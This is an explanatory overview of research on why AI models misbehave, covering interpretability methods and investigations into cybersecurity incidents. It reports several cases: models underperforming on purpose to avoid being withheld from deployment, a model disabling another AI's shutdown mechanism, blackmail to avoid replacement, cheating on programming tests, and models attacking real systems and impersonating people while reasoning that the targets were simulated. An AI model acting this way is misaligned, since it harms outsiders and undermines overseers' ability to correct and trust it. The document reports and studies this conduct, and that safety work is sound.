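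A similar explanation seems to fit some cases of deliberate underperformance. Gerson and Aditya, in *How to design environments for understanding model motives* (2026), told models they were taking a test to see whether they could be deployed. A file added that any model scoring above 50% would not be deployed and would have some of its knowledge removed. DeepSeek R1, which could score almost 100%, scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs. Its written reasoning suggested that it thought the user wanted a low score, since the test's stated purpose was to find out whether it could be deployed. Two rewrites of the instructions reduced R1's rate to 6.5% and 4.2%. For o3, the more effective rewrite reduced it from 31.6% to zero.

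But the rewrites may have done more than clear up a misunderstanding. One included a comment telling models to ignore the section about the consequences of a high score, and the other moved that section to a log of changes at the bottom of the file. Either change could have made the consequences seem less important to a model that was in fact motivated by them. *Why did my model do that?* calls changing the prompt by far the most effective way to check a suspected motive, but warns that it is hard to know what a given change altered.

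Other experiments are harder to explain by an emphasis on finishing a task. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz left out any language stressing the importance of the models' goals. Gemini 3 Flash still disabled the shutdown mechanism of another AI it had a history of good relations with. This could reflect a desire to protect the other model, but mentioning the good relations may also have suggested to Gemini that the story called for loyalty. Gerson and Aditya recommend avoiding such cues because they always allow this second explanation.

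### Desperation and blackmail

Researchers at Anthropic changed a model's internal activity, rather than its instructions as in the shutdown experiments, to see how representations of emotions affect what a model does. For *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, then ran the stories back through the model and identified a pattern of activity for each emotion. These patterns responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. As the painkiller dose a user reported taking increased, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger and the "calm" pattern weakened.

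In one scenario, the model played Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learned from emails that another AI would soon replace it, and that the executive responsible was having an affair. An early version of the model chose blackmail 22% of the time across a set of similar scenarios, though the released version rarely does. The "desperate" pattern was active while Alex read the executive's desperate emails. It then became active in response to Alex's own situation, and spiked as the model reasoned that only seven minutes remained and decided on blackmail.

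Strengthening the "desperate" pattern made blackmail more common, and strengthening the "calm" pattern made it less common. Weakening the "nervous" pattern also made blackmail more common, perhaps because the model became less hesitant. A moderate increase in the anger pattern led to more blackmail, but after a large increase the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage.

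The "desperate" pattern is partly a concept, because it also represents the desperation of other people in the text. When it represents the model's own character, it works more like a mood than a desire. Strengthening the pattern also made Claude more likely to cheat on programming tests that it couldn't pass honestly. A desire to avoid replacement should help to explain why Alex blackmails the executive, but not why Claude cheats. A mood can affect behaviour in both situations, since it makes drastic actions more likely whatever the goal is.

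The pattern shows some of the fading we would expect from a desire. In the programming task, it rose with each failure and fell when the cheating solution passed the tests. But in the blackmail scenario, it returned to normal when the model went back to writing ordinary emails, so it may track how urgent the current text is, regardless of whether the threat remains. Anthropic found that the emotion patterns mostly represent whatever is relevant to the text at hand rather than a lasting state of the model. The experiment also doesn't show where the goal of avoiding replacement is represented, if it is represented anywhere in particular.

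### Why steering doesn't identify the original cause

Strengthening desperation makes blackmail more likely, but that doesn't show that desperation caused any particular case of blackmail. Similarly, alcohol makes people more likely to insult their boss, but many people also do so when sober.

Suppose the model resorts to blackmail whenever the total push towards it is above 10. In one run, the affair contributes 6, the threat of replacement 5 and desperation 1, for a total of 12. The model would have resorted to blackmail even without the desperation, because the other two add up to 11. In another run, the contributions are 5, 3 and 1, so the total is 9 and there is no blackmail. If researchers add 4 units of desperation to the second run, the total rises to 13 and the model resorts to blackmail. If they add enough calm to the first run to subtract 3, the total falls to 9 and the blackmail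 stops. Both kinds of steering work, even though the original desperation made no difference in either run.

Steering can also create conditions that would never occur naturally. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models how pushing a model's activations along some direction affects its preferences. The effect is roughly proportional to the push at first, but stops being so as the activations leave their usual range. When Anthropic's researchers pushed the model strongly away from calm, it wrote "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH." We can learn little from that output about a run in which the model reasoned its way to blackmail in ordinary sentences.

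The recordings show that the "desperate" pattern was strong when the model chose blackmail, which steering alone can't show. To find out whether the pattern was necessary, researchers could go back to runs that ended in blackmail and reduce it to its level during an ordinary email, leaving everything else the same. In the first run of the example, the model would still choose blackmail. Researchers would need to repeat each run many times from the same point, because a model picks its words partly at random and might choose differently even without the change.

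The same applies to a desire to amuse. If researchers found a direction that made a model tell jokes when strengthened, the original scarecrow joke could still have come from memory, triggered by the words "Why did the". A more useful experiment would be to remove that direction while the model answers the original question. If the model still gives the punchline, it didn't need the desire to amuse.

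## Asking the system, and translating its activity into words

The easiest way to find out why someone told a joke is to ask them. People usually have an answer, but it can be wrong even when it is sincere.

### People who explain choices they never made

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments on whether people know what influences them. In one of their own, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pair on the far right was preferred by 40% of the shoppers, and the pair on the far left by only 12%. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often infer a plausible cause for their choices, much as an onlooker would, rather than observing the actual cause.

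Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that the shoppers may have been right. If they looked from left to right and switched to each new pair unless it seemed worse, they would tend to choose the last pair while thinking only about quality. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people who think aloud during a task can report what they are attending to fairly well, but that explanations given afterwards are less reliable.

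In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues ran an experiment that made false explanations easier to spot. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. On three of 15 trials they used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed 13% of the swaps at once, and about a quarter by the most generous count. Some justified the choice with details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. In 2013 Claire Petitmengin and colleagues found that people noticed about 80% of swaps if an interviewer had helped them recall how they chose, compared with a third without this help. The original result shows that people can sincerely explain a choice they never made, but it doesn't show that their ordinary explanations are false.

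Experiments on split-brain patients let researchers compare a person's explanation of a choice with its real cause. Surgeons had cut the main connection between the halves of these patients' brains to treat epilepsy, an operation few people have had. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to one patient's left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, and a snowy scene to his right hemisphere. His right hand picked a picture of a chicken, and his left hand picked a shovel. He explained that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His explanation was fluent and reasonable but wrong, because his right hemisphere had chosen the shovel to go with the snow.

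### A model explains its arithmetic

Claude 3.5 Haiku made a similar mistake about its own arithmetic. When Lindsey and colleagues asked how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. It had in fact used separate routes to find a rough total and the last digit. Its training data included many explanations of addition written by people, and it could repeat them without any access to how it adds.

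A more limited report would name only the information that affected an answer. In *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), models answer a question after reading text that points to a particular answer, then list what they relied on. A model makes an omission when it fails to list something that influenced its answer, and a false attribution when it lists something that didn't. Accuracy is one minus the average of the two error rates. A model that always reports relying on nothing makes no false attributions but omits every influence, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing.

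### Planted thoughts

To check a report about an internal state, researchers need to know what the state is. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic solved this problem by creating the state. For example, Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. Lindsey then added the result to the model's activations, told the model that someone might have planted a thought, and asked whether it detected one.

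With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the planted concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without a planted concept, it never reported one. It reported the thought before writing anything about the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the thought from its own words. Planting concepts didn't make the model answer yes to unrelated questions, which rules out a general tendency to agree. But when Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just two of 50 answers suggested it had detected the concept.

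*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces this ability in Gemma-3 27B. Some features, called gates, favour the answer "no" by default. A planted concept activates other features that suppress the gates. Before its training as an assistant, the model reported a thought about 40% of the time, whether or not one had been planted. In the trained model, removing a direction linked to refusing requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from zero to 7.3%. Low success rates may partly reflect the model's tendency not to report thoughts it can detect.

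The parts of the model that detect a planted concept are largely separate from the parts that name it, so a model can correctly report that it has a thought but misidentify the content. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found this pattern in large open models, which often detected a planted concept and then guessed a common word such as "apple".

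Another of Lindsey's tests resembles the experiment with swapped photographs. Lindsey forced the model to answer with an unrelated word, then asked whether it had meant to. The model usually replied that the word was an accident. If Lindsey had planted the concept for that word in the model's activations before the forced answer, the model more often said it had meant the word and gave a reason. Planting the concept afterwards had no such effect. The model apparently used its earlier activity to judge what it had intended, which is a kind of introspection, but it made up the reason.

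### Comparing written reasoning with circuits

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Shen and colleagues test whether this text matches the computation behind it by making a small attribution graph for each sentence. They use another network to compress each graph into a list of numbers. For comparison, they average the model's activations over the words of each sentence.

Each sentence now has two descriptions, one based on circuits and one on the displayed text. Within each set of descriptions, the researchers link every sentence to the next and to later sentences with similar descriptions. They then calculate how well the two networks match, comparing both sentences and links. A poor match suggests that the written reasoning is unfaithful.

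The method detected unfaithful reasoning better than earlier ones on four collections of examples, but the labels in these collections are based on observable signs of unfaithfulness because nobody has a complete record of the model's real reasons. A poor match also warns only that the stated reasoning may be unfaithful, without identifying the real reasons. If a model wrote that it had considered several puns about scarecrows, the score might suggest that it hadn't, but would not show that it had memorised the joke.

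### Asking another model

Researchers can also train a model to describe another model's activations in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained such activation verbalisers to answer questions. The method works like this:

1. Run the target model on a text and record its activations at one or more tokens.
2. Write a question for the oracle, which is a copy of the target model with extra training. Put a placeholder in the question for each recorded activation.
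3. Scale each recorded activation to match the size of the oracle's own activity at the placeholder, and add it there.
4. Let the oracle answer in words.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples with known answers. In some, the oracle had to answer questions about instructions the target model had received, such as to talk like a pirate. In others, it had to answer yes-or-no questions about a text, or predict up to 20 tokens before or after the ones whose activity had been recorded.

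The oracles could then do some tasks they hadn't been trained on. In one test, the target models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internal activity. But oracles often give wrong answers without indicating uncertainty, and their answers don't show which part of an activation they used.

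An oracle may also be guessing from context. If it can recover "Why did the scarecrow win an award?" from the activations, it can predict a pun about fields without detecting any planning of one. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested this with earlier verbalisers in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025). On simple factual questions, a Llama verbaliser scored 64%, as did an ordinary Llama model given only the text. With Ministral, another small model, the verbaliser scored 61% and the model given only the text scored 68%.

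For a stricter test, they invented people with imaginary countries, foods and hobbies, and varied which model learned about them:

| Who knew the invented facts | Average accuracy of the trained verbaliser |
|---|---|
| Only the target model | 0% |
| Both models | 24% |
| Only the verbaliser | 27% |

A faithful verbaliser should have failed in the last case, because the target's activations couldn't contain facts the target had never learned. Some of the correct answers could have been lucky guesses, since each question in the last two cases had at most ten possible answers. But the complete failure in the first row is hard to explain if the verbaliser was reading the target's knowledge.

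Karvonen and colleagues did better on a similar test, in which only the target had learned randomly assigned facts about invented people. Their oracles answered about 14% of open questions correctly for the open models and 35% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, against roughly 5% for untrained open models. So the oracles can recover some of the target's knowledge. But *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can look better than it is by reconstructing the surrounding text. It recommends more natural training conversations and activations from several layers and tokens.

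### Descriptions that must rebuild the activations

A question can suggest its own answer. For example, an oracle asked whether a model was thinking about fields may agree because fields suit a scarecrow. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of the target model instead of asking questions. The verbaliser receives an activation and describes it in up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor sees only this description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that help the reconstructor, and improves the reconstructor at the same time.

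They score the result as

1 − (error of the rebuilt activation) / (error of always guessing the average activation)

where each error is an average squared distance. If guessing the average gives an error of 1 and the rebuilt activations give 0.3, the score is 0.7. Both copies first practise on summaries by another model, which typically brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

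The two copies could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the useful information seems to be in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions identify something the model uses. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line about the man who grabbed a carrot, and the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. In that description, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then rebuilt activations from both the original and the edited version. When they added the difference between the two to the model's real activations, the model wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Such edits worked about half the time.

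The edit might just have made the word "mouse" more likely. Another experiment avoids that problem. The researchers asked Opus for an odd number under a system prompt that rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even number. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference, it gave odd numbers more often. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model used, although the original behaviour was sensitive to small changes in the set-up.

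The descriptions also contain many false claims, such as quotations that aren't in the text. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim tends to damage the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect is too noisy to be used to check individual claims. These findings concern claims about the text, which researchers can verify by reading it. Claims about what the model was thinking could be less reliable.

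In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that reconstructing an activation from a description shows only that the description identifies the activation. A library's shelf mark identifies a book without describing it. Similarly, "a rhyme about a prize-winning farmer" might be enough to reconstruct the activation for the scarecrow joke, though the joke has no rhyme and no farmer. Šekrst and Geld compare this to people whose accounts of themselves differ from what governs their behaviour. The editing experiments partly answer the objection, but only for the claims that researchers edit.

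A high similarity score also needs to be compared with a baseline. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) measures how closely reconstructions resemble activations from unrelated texts. If a reconstruction's similarity is 0.90 to the right activation and 0.85 to unrelated ones, the description has added little.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, train the reconstructor to predict the whole range of activations that fit a description, rather than a single best guess. Suppose one description fits activations of 9 and 11 equally often, while another fits 10 three-quarters of the time and 8 or 12 otherwise. The best single guess is 10 for both, with an average squared error of 1, so ordinary training scores the two descriptions the same. Predicting the whole range kept most of the benefit of training while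 limiting the growth of false claims.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether descriptions of a model's activations could reveal hidden knowledge, show that a hint had misled the model, or show that it was making something up without saying so. With ordinary training, scores on all the tests improved early, but some later got worse. Using activations from several layers and tokens helped, as did other changes that reduced false claims.

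### Words a model is ready to use

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, a method that translates a model's activations into individual words rather than sentences. It searches for directions in the activations that make the model more likely to output a particular word, immediately or later.

To build the lens, the researchers measured how small changes to the activations at one layer would affect the model's final activations at the same token and later ones. They averaged these effects over a thousand texts. In symbols,

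J = average of (change in final activations / change in activations at this layer)

J is a large table of numbers called a Jacobian. Multiplying an activation by J and applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of words. Averaging across texts matters because a direction can raise a word's score for reasons specific to one text. Suppose a small push along one direction raises the score for "field" by 0.6 in a text about farming, 0.5 in one about football and 0.1 in one about salad. The average is 0.4, so this direction generally prepares the model to output "field". A direction that raised the score only after "outstanding in his" would average close to zero.

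The lens can reveal steps that the model never writes down. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider". Swapping the spider direction for the ant direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 reached the top of the list first, then 42 and 49 at successively later layers.

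An idea can also be present without being used. In another test, Sonnet read a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. When researchers swapped it for "French", the model changed its answer when asked to name the passage's language or a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The paper describes tasks like continuing the passage as automatic, by analogy with things people do without deliberate thought.

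The patterns the lens reads typically account for no more than a tenth of the variation in a model's activations. In its basic form, the lens also has no entry for a word that the model splits into several tokens, as some models may do with "scarecrow". *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, written at Anthropic's request, distinguishes the space the lens measures from the model's real space of thoughts, which the lens is only meant to approximate. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the method didn't work on a much older and smaller model.

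### Translating the scarecrow joke

Suppose a perfect translator described a model's activity just before it wrote "outstanding": "This is a riddle about a scarecrow that won an award. Scarecrows stand in fields. The answer should be funny, and 'outstanding' suits both the award and the field." This would tell us which ideas were present, including some that never appeared in the model's output. It would be much better than asking the model, because the answer might describe a search for puns that never took place.

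But the same description could fit a model that composed the joke and one that recited it while representing its meaning. We couldn't tell from it whether "field" led to "outstanding", "outstanding" led to "field", or a memory of the whole joke produced both. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that their descriptions don't show how representations combine across layers or what algorithm a model follows. The phrase "the answer should be funny" wouldn't establish that the model wanted to amuse anyone, either.

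Translations from successive layers would help establish the order. Researchers could also test the role of "field" by changing it to "sea" in the description, as they changed the rabbit to a mouse. If the model still wrote "outstanding", the field may have been present in the model's activity but unnecessary for the next word, like "Spanish" in the passage that the model continued.

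## Investigations of real decisions by advanced models

When a model does something harmful outside an experiment on its motives, investigators start with only a record of what it read, wrote and did, and they have no known answer to check their explanation against. But unlike people who investigate human wrongdoing, they can return the model to any point in the record, change something and see what it does.

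Anthropic's *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. In each exercise, the model was asked to find a hidden piece of information in a simulated network and told that it had no internet access, but it did because of configuration errors.

| Model | What it did | How it described its targets |
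|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that outside systems installed | Part of a simulation |
| An internal research model | Broke into the systems of unrelated organisations | Part of a copy of the internet, until it recognised a real company |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target | Real, but part of the exercise |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outsider's systems after its own target became unreachable | Part of the exercise |

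Anthropic has studied the first three in depth.

### Checking the model's own explanation

According to Mythos 5's written reasoning, the model acted as it did because it thought everything it touched was simulated. Anthropic at first accepted explanations of this kind. In July, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) treated the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

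The change was partly due to a test of whether the belief was reasonable. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results the model had received during the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the record. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs at only about 1% of its actions. For 72% of its actions it described the results as part of the simulation, and for the rest it didn't raise the question.

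Part of this gap is excusable. The copies had not read the statement that there was no internet access, and reading it would also change how a model interprets other evidence. But Mythos 5 never systematically checked whether the internet it had reached was real.

Researchers also paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it settled on its plan, it acknowledged this in about 88% of its answers. This fell to about 15% by action 250 of some 1,880, and was near zero when the model carried out the plan. If the model had only been weighing the evidence, it should have acknowledged the possibility more often over time, because signs that the internet was real kept accumulating.

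The answers also varied with the audience. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time in one set of questions, and 27% of the time when researchers described the question as a private note. In one exchange, it estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When researchers asked why it was going ahead, it called the 5% a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1% or 2%. It responded by expressing more certainty in 56% of such exchanges, and stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%. These answers can't all be honest reports of one belief, although Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

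### Rerunning the decision

If Mythos 5 acted harmfully because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made the harmful acts less common. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from just before it committed to its plan, adding realistic details to what it had just read. The share of reruns in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside the exercise about as often as before, in roughly 45% of reruns.

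The stated belief therefore mattered less than the model's reasoning suggested, but it wasn't irrelevant. When researchers added a line stating that the connection led to the public internet, the model abandoned its original route in every rerun, which suspicion alone had not made it do. In 22% of the reruns, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

It also mattered how recently the model had read something. Researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were within its limits:

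| Turns the model took after the reminder | Reruns that stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth. On this explanation, the model took each step partly because it had taken the previous one, which is more like a habit than a desire.

The internal research model's decision to stop attacking shows how much a single decision can depend on chance. The model stopped after it recognised a real company's name. When researchers reran it from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. When they replaced the name with a fictional one, it never stopped. The real name was apparently a cause of the original decision, but it raised the chance of stopping only from about zero to about one in twenty. When they began the model's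 next thought with a statement that the company was real, it always stopped.

The same model had begun attacking outsiders after its assigned target shut down. In another set of reruns, researchers told the model it could end the task without penalty if the exercise was broken. It then gave up every time within four turns of discovering the shutdown. The lack of a permitted way to stop was therefore one of the conditions that led to the attack.

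Reruns separated two explanations particularly well for Claude Opus 4.7. The model had recognised that its target was a real company, so it might have been indifferent to harming one, or it might have thought it had permission. Evidence that the business had existed for years barely changed how often the model acted on the company's system (67% of reruns, compared with 69% without the evidence). A notice that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and in nearly all of those reruns the model only read information. A direct prohibition in the instructions cut it to zero. The model's decision evidently depended on whether it believed it had permission, but it was careless about that belief. In reruns, its reasoning questioned ownership or permission only 1.5% of the time.

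Reruns limit all of these results because they start partway through a record, with the model's earlier actions already in place, and a second model has to invent the replies the first model receives. They show what the model tends to do from that point, which may differ from what it would do if it faced the whole situation from the start.

### What the activations added

Anthropic also used natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into descriptions, to look for doubts that Mythos 5 hadn't written down. For 234 actions, the model described the environment as simulated in its reasoning. For 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder descriptions indicated that something was real, although nothing in the surrounding text did.

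A second tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a particular word. It found signs of words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar sentences. The model wrote no such words there.

These results fit the idea that the model had doubts it did not express, but they are weak evidence for it. One description mentioned a real payment page where the model had written about a simulated one, but "real" is ambiguous here and could just mean that the page looked exactly like a genuine one. Anthropic considers the results inconclusive on their own.

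The descriptions also repeatedly mentioned rationalising, or something like building a justification, for 103 of 2,430 answers (about 4%) in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless. Anthropic points out that this may simply describe the text, because the model was writing an argument for carrying on. Comparing two groups of answers from the internal research model helped a little in judging this. The signal appeared in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it would not attack a real target but carried on anyway, and reliably in none of the answers in which it accepted that the targets were real and stopped.

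Anthropic trusts the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions more than these tools, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. The tools' readings would be more useful if investigators also intervened on the activations. They could strengthen "the network is real" in Mythos 5's activations, much as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed a rabbit to a mouse, and see whether the model stopped.

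Without an intervention, researchers can't be sure even whether a feature promotes or inhibits an action. According to Anthropic's risk report, Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, sometimes took concerning actions to get around obstacles. If features for security risk were active during one of those actions, they could be part of the motive, or they could normally hold the model back, like the "nervous" pattern in the blackmail experiment.

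### The UK AI Security Institute's investigation

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran security exercises with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, it tried to get harmful code accepted into a real software project, partly by pretending to be several people.

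In August, UK AISI's *Incident Report* first examined the circumstances. The task was very hard, and in some runs faulty instructions seemed to rule out every legitimate solution. Nobody had told Mythos 5 to leave outsiders alone. But the model had also acted this way in some runs with adequate instructions, so the faulty instructions could not fully explain it. The Institute did not settle what the model had believed.

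Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied that question for the Institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. During a long task, a model periodically replaces its record with a summary and continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack on the software project and added as many as 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the project's maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. Then they either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it directly about the situation.

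Once it had about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Even with all 16, it carried on with the attack in all 25 reruns, counting preparations as well as attempts. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, the model carried on in three of 25. Anthropic, by contrast, found that a plain statement about the public internet was enough to stop the model. Timing may explain the difference. Anthropic put its statement in the last thing the model had read, while the Institute put its clarifications in a summary that the model then worked from for up to 50 turns.

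Järviniemi and colleagues also collected 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 often cited signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools, as many human programmers do. It sometimes cited the date, 2026, as proof of a simulation, although the date was correct. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found pointed towards a simulation. They conclude that Mythos 5 engaged in a form of "motivated reasoning", in which the model's conclusion depends partly on whether that conclusion would let it carry on. They think the motive was probably to complete the task, but acknowledge that this is hard to analyse.

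The one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it seems, because the maintainer was real and anyone arguing for a true conclusion has less need of bad arguments. Mythos 5 also used more bad arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, which is stronger evidence because it makes lack of ability an unlikely explanation.

Both organisations favour the same motive, which is wanting to finish the task. Anthropic attributes its own incidents to biased reasoning and to recklessness in pursuit of the task, and found no evidence of goals beyond it. Wanting to finish looks like a desire in the working sense, since Mythos 5 tried one method after another to reach the same outcome. It is less clear whether this desire distorted the model's reasoning or whether the model would have continued through momentum anyway. The reruns also do not identify the neurons or features that carried the desire.

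### Why did newer models behave better?

Anthropic and the Institute both found that Mythos 5 behaved worst and that newer Claude models did better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped, while the Institute says it cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised they were being tested.

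Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often each tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider. They also examined the reasons the models gave for not trying.

| Model | Tried to deliver harmful code | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harm, or the limits of the task |
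| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harm, or the limits of the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harm, or the limits of the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harm, or the limits of the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harm, or the limits of the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both had perfect scores, apparently for different reasons. If GPT-5.5 held back mostly because the attack was difficult, a more capable model with the same outlook might go ahead. GPT-6 Astra's score is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it correctly stated that the results it was getting were fabricated.

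In only 2% of runs, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as intended. The newer Anthropic models considered this much more often. They may therefore have behaved well because they had identified the test's purpose, and they might behave worse when they see no sign of a test.

Anthropic's evidence for the other explanation comes from a separate set of simulated situations, in which a grading model scored biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. Opus 5's median score improved from 5 early in one stage of its training to 1 later on. Anthropic also found that adding more alignment training reduced biased reasoning. This shows that training can change the behaviour, but a model that had become better at recognising tests might improve in the same way. In Anthropic's own imitation of the security exercises, Mythos 5 did something severely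 harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only when they correctly described the situation as simulated in their reasoning.

It would be more informative to suppress the newer models' representation of being tested and check whether they became more aggressive than to look only at runs in which a model voiced no suspicion. Those runs would be inconclusive, because the model might have suspected a test without writing it down.

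### How far back does the cause go?

Even a complete account of the activations during an act would not explain why training left the model disposed to reason as it did, which is Yudkowsky and Soares's harder question in this context. In the joke example, an active feature for a stored punchline could explain the model's answer, but the model would have stored the punchline because its training text contained many copies of the joke.

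To find the origin of Mythos 5's behaviour, Anthropic searched its records of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards. About 2% to 3% of the model's attempts contained mild forms of biased reasoning, such as arguing that a forbidden shortcut was acceptable because the tests wouldn't check for it. The share fell from 3.4% early in this stage to 2.0% late in it, whereas we would expect it to rise if rewards had strongly encouraged such reasoning.

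Behaviour closer to the incident was much rarer. In about 0.025% of attempts (one in 4,000), the model reasoned that it was in a simulation while behaving badly and calling the behaviour acceptable. These cases were concentrated in a group of computer tasks, some of which were faulty and had no legitimate solution. They resemble the incident, in which Mythos 5 also met an obstacle and decided that nothing was real. In training, though, the websites really were fake, so the reasoning was correct and harmed nobody. It is not known whether these cases led to the incident, because Anthropic did not identify a single root cause and can't explain why the problem was so severe in this model.

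Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them complete the task, whether or not it is true. They acknowledge that their evidence is indirect, because they lack information about how Anthropic trained the model. Anthropic's figures don't support a simple version of this hypothesis, though a rate of mild cases is weak evidence about a tendency that appears only in long, nearly impossible tasks.

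Changing a model's training gives stronger evidence about the effects of that training. For an earlier study, Anthropic had deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 in settings that encouraged reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task as intended. In a simplified simulation of an attack that OpenAI's models had carried out, this version attacked in 38% of runs. None of the eight ordinary models did, including the ordinary Opus 4.8. Such training can therefore produce this behaviour. To show that it did so in Mythos 5, researchers would have to retrain the model without the suspect tasks and rerun the incident. This is the same kind of test as switching off a neuron, but far more expensive.

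### From full understanding to practical questions

Two of the leading interpretability teams have stopped treating full understanding as their main aim. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well. The team would choose problems that suited its skills and measure its progress by experiment. It believed this approach had already proved more promising. The post's first example is work by Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less aware of being evaluated. Applying the same technique to the newer Claude models could help settle the disagreement over why they behaved better.

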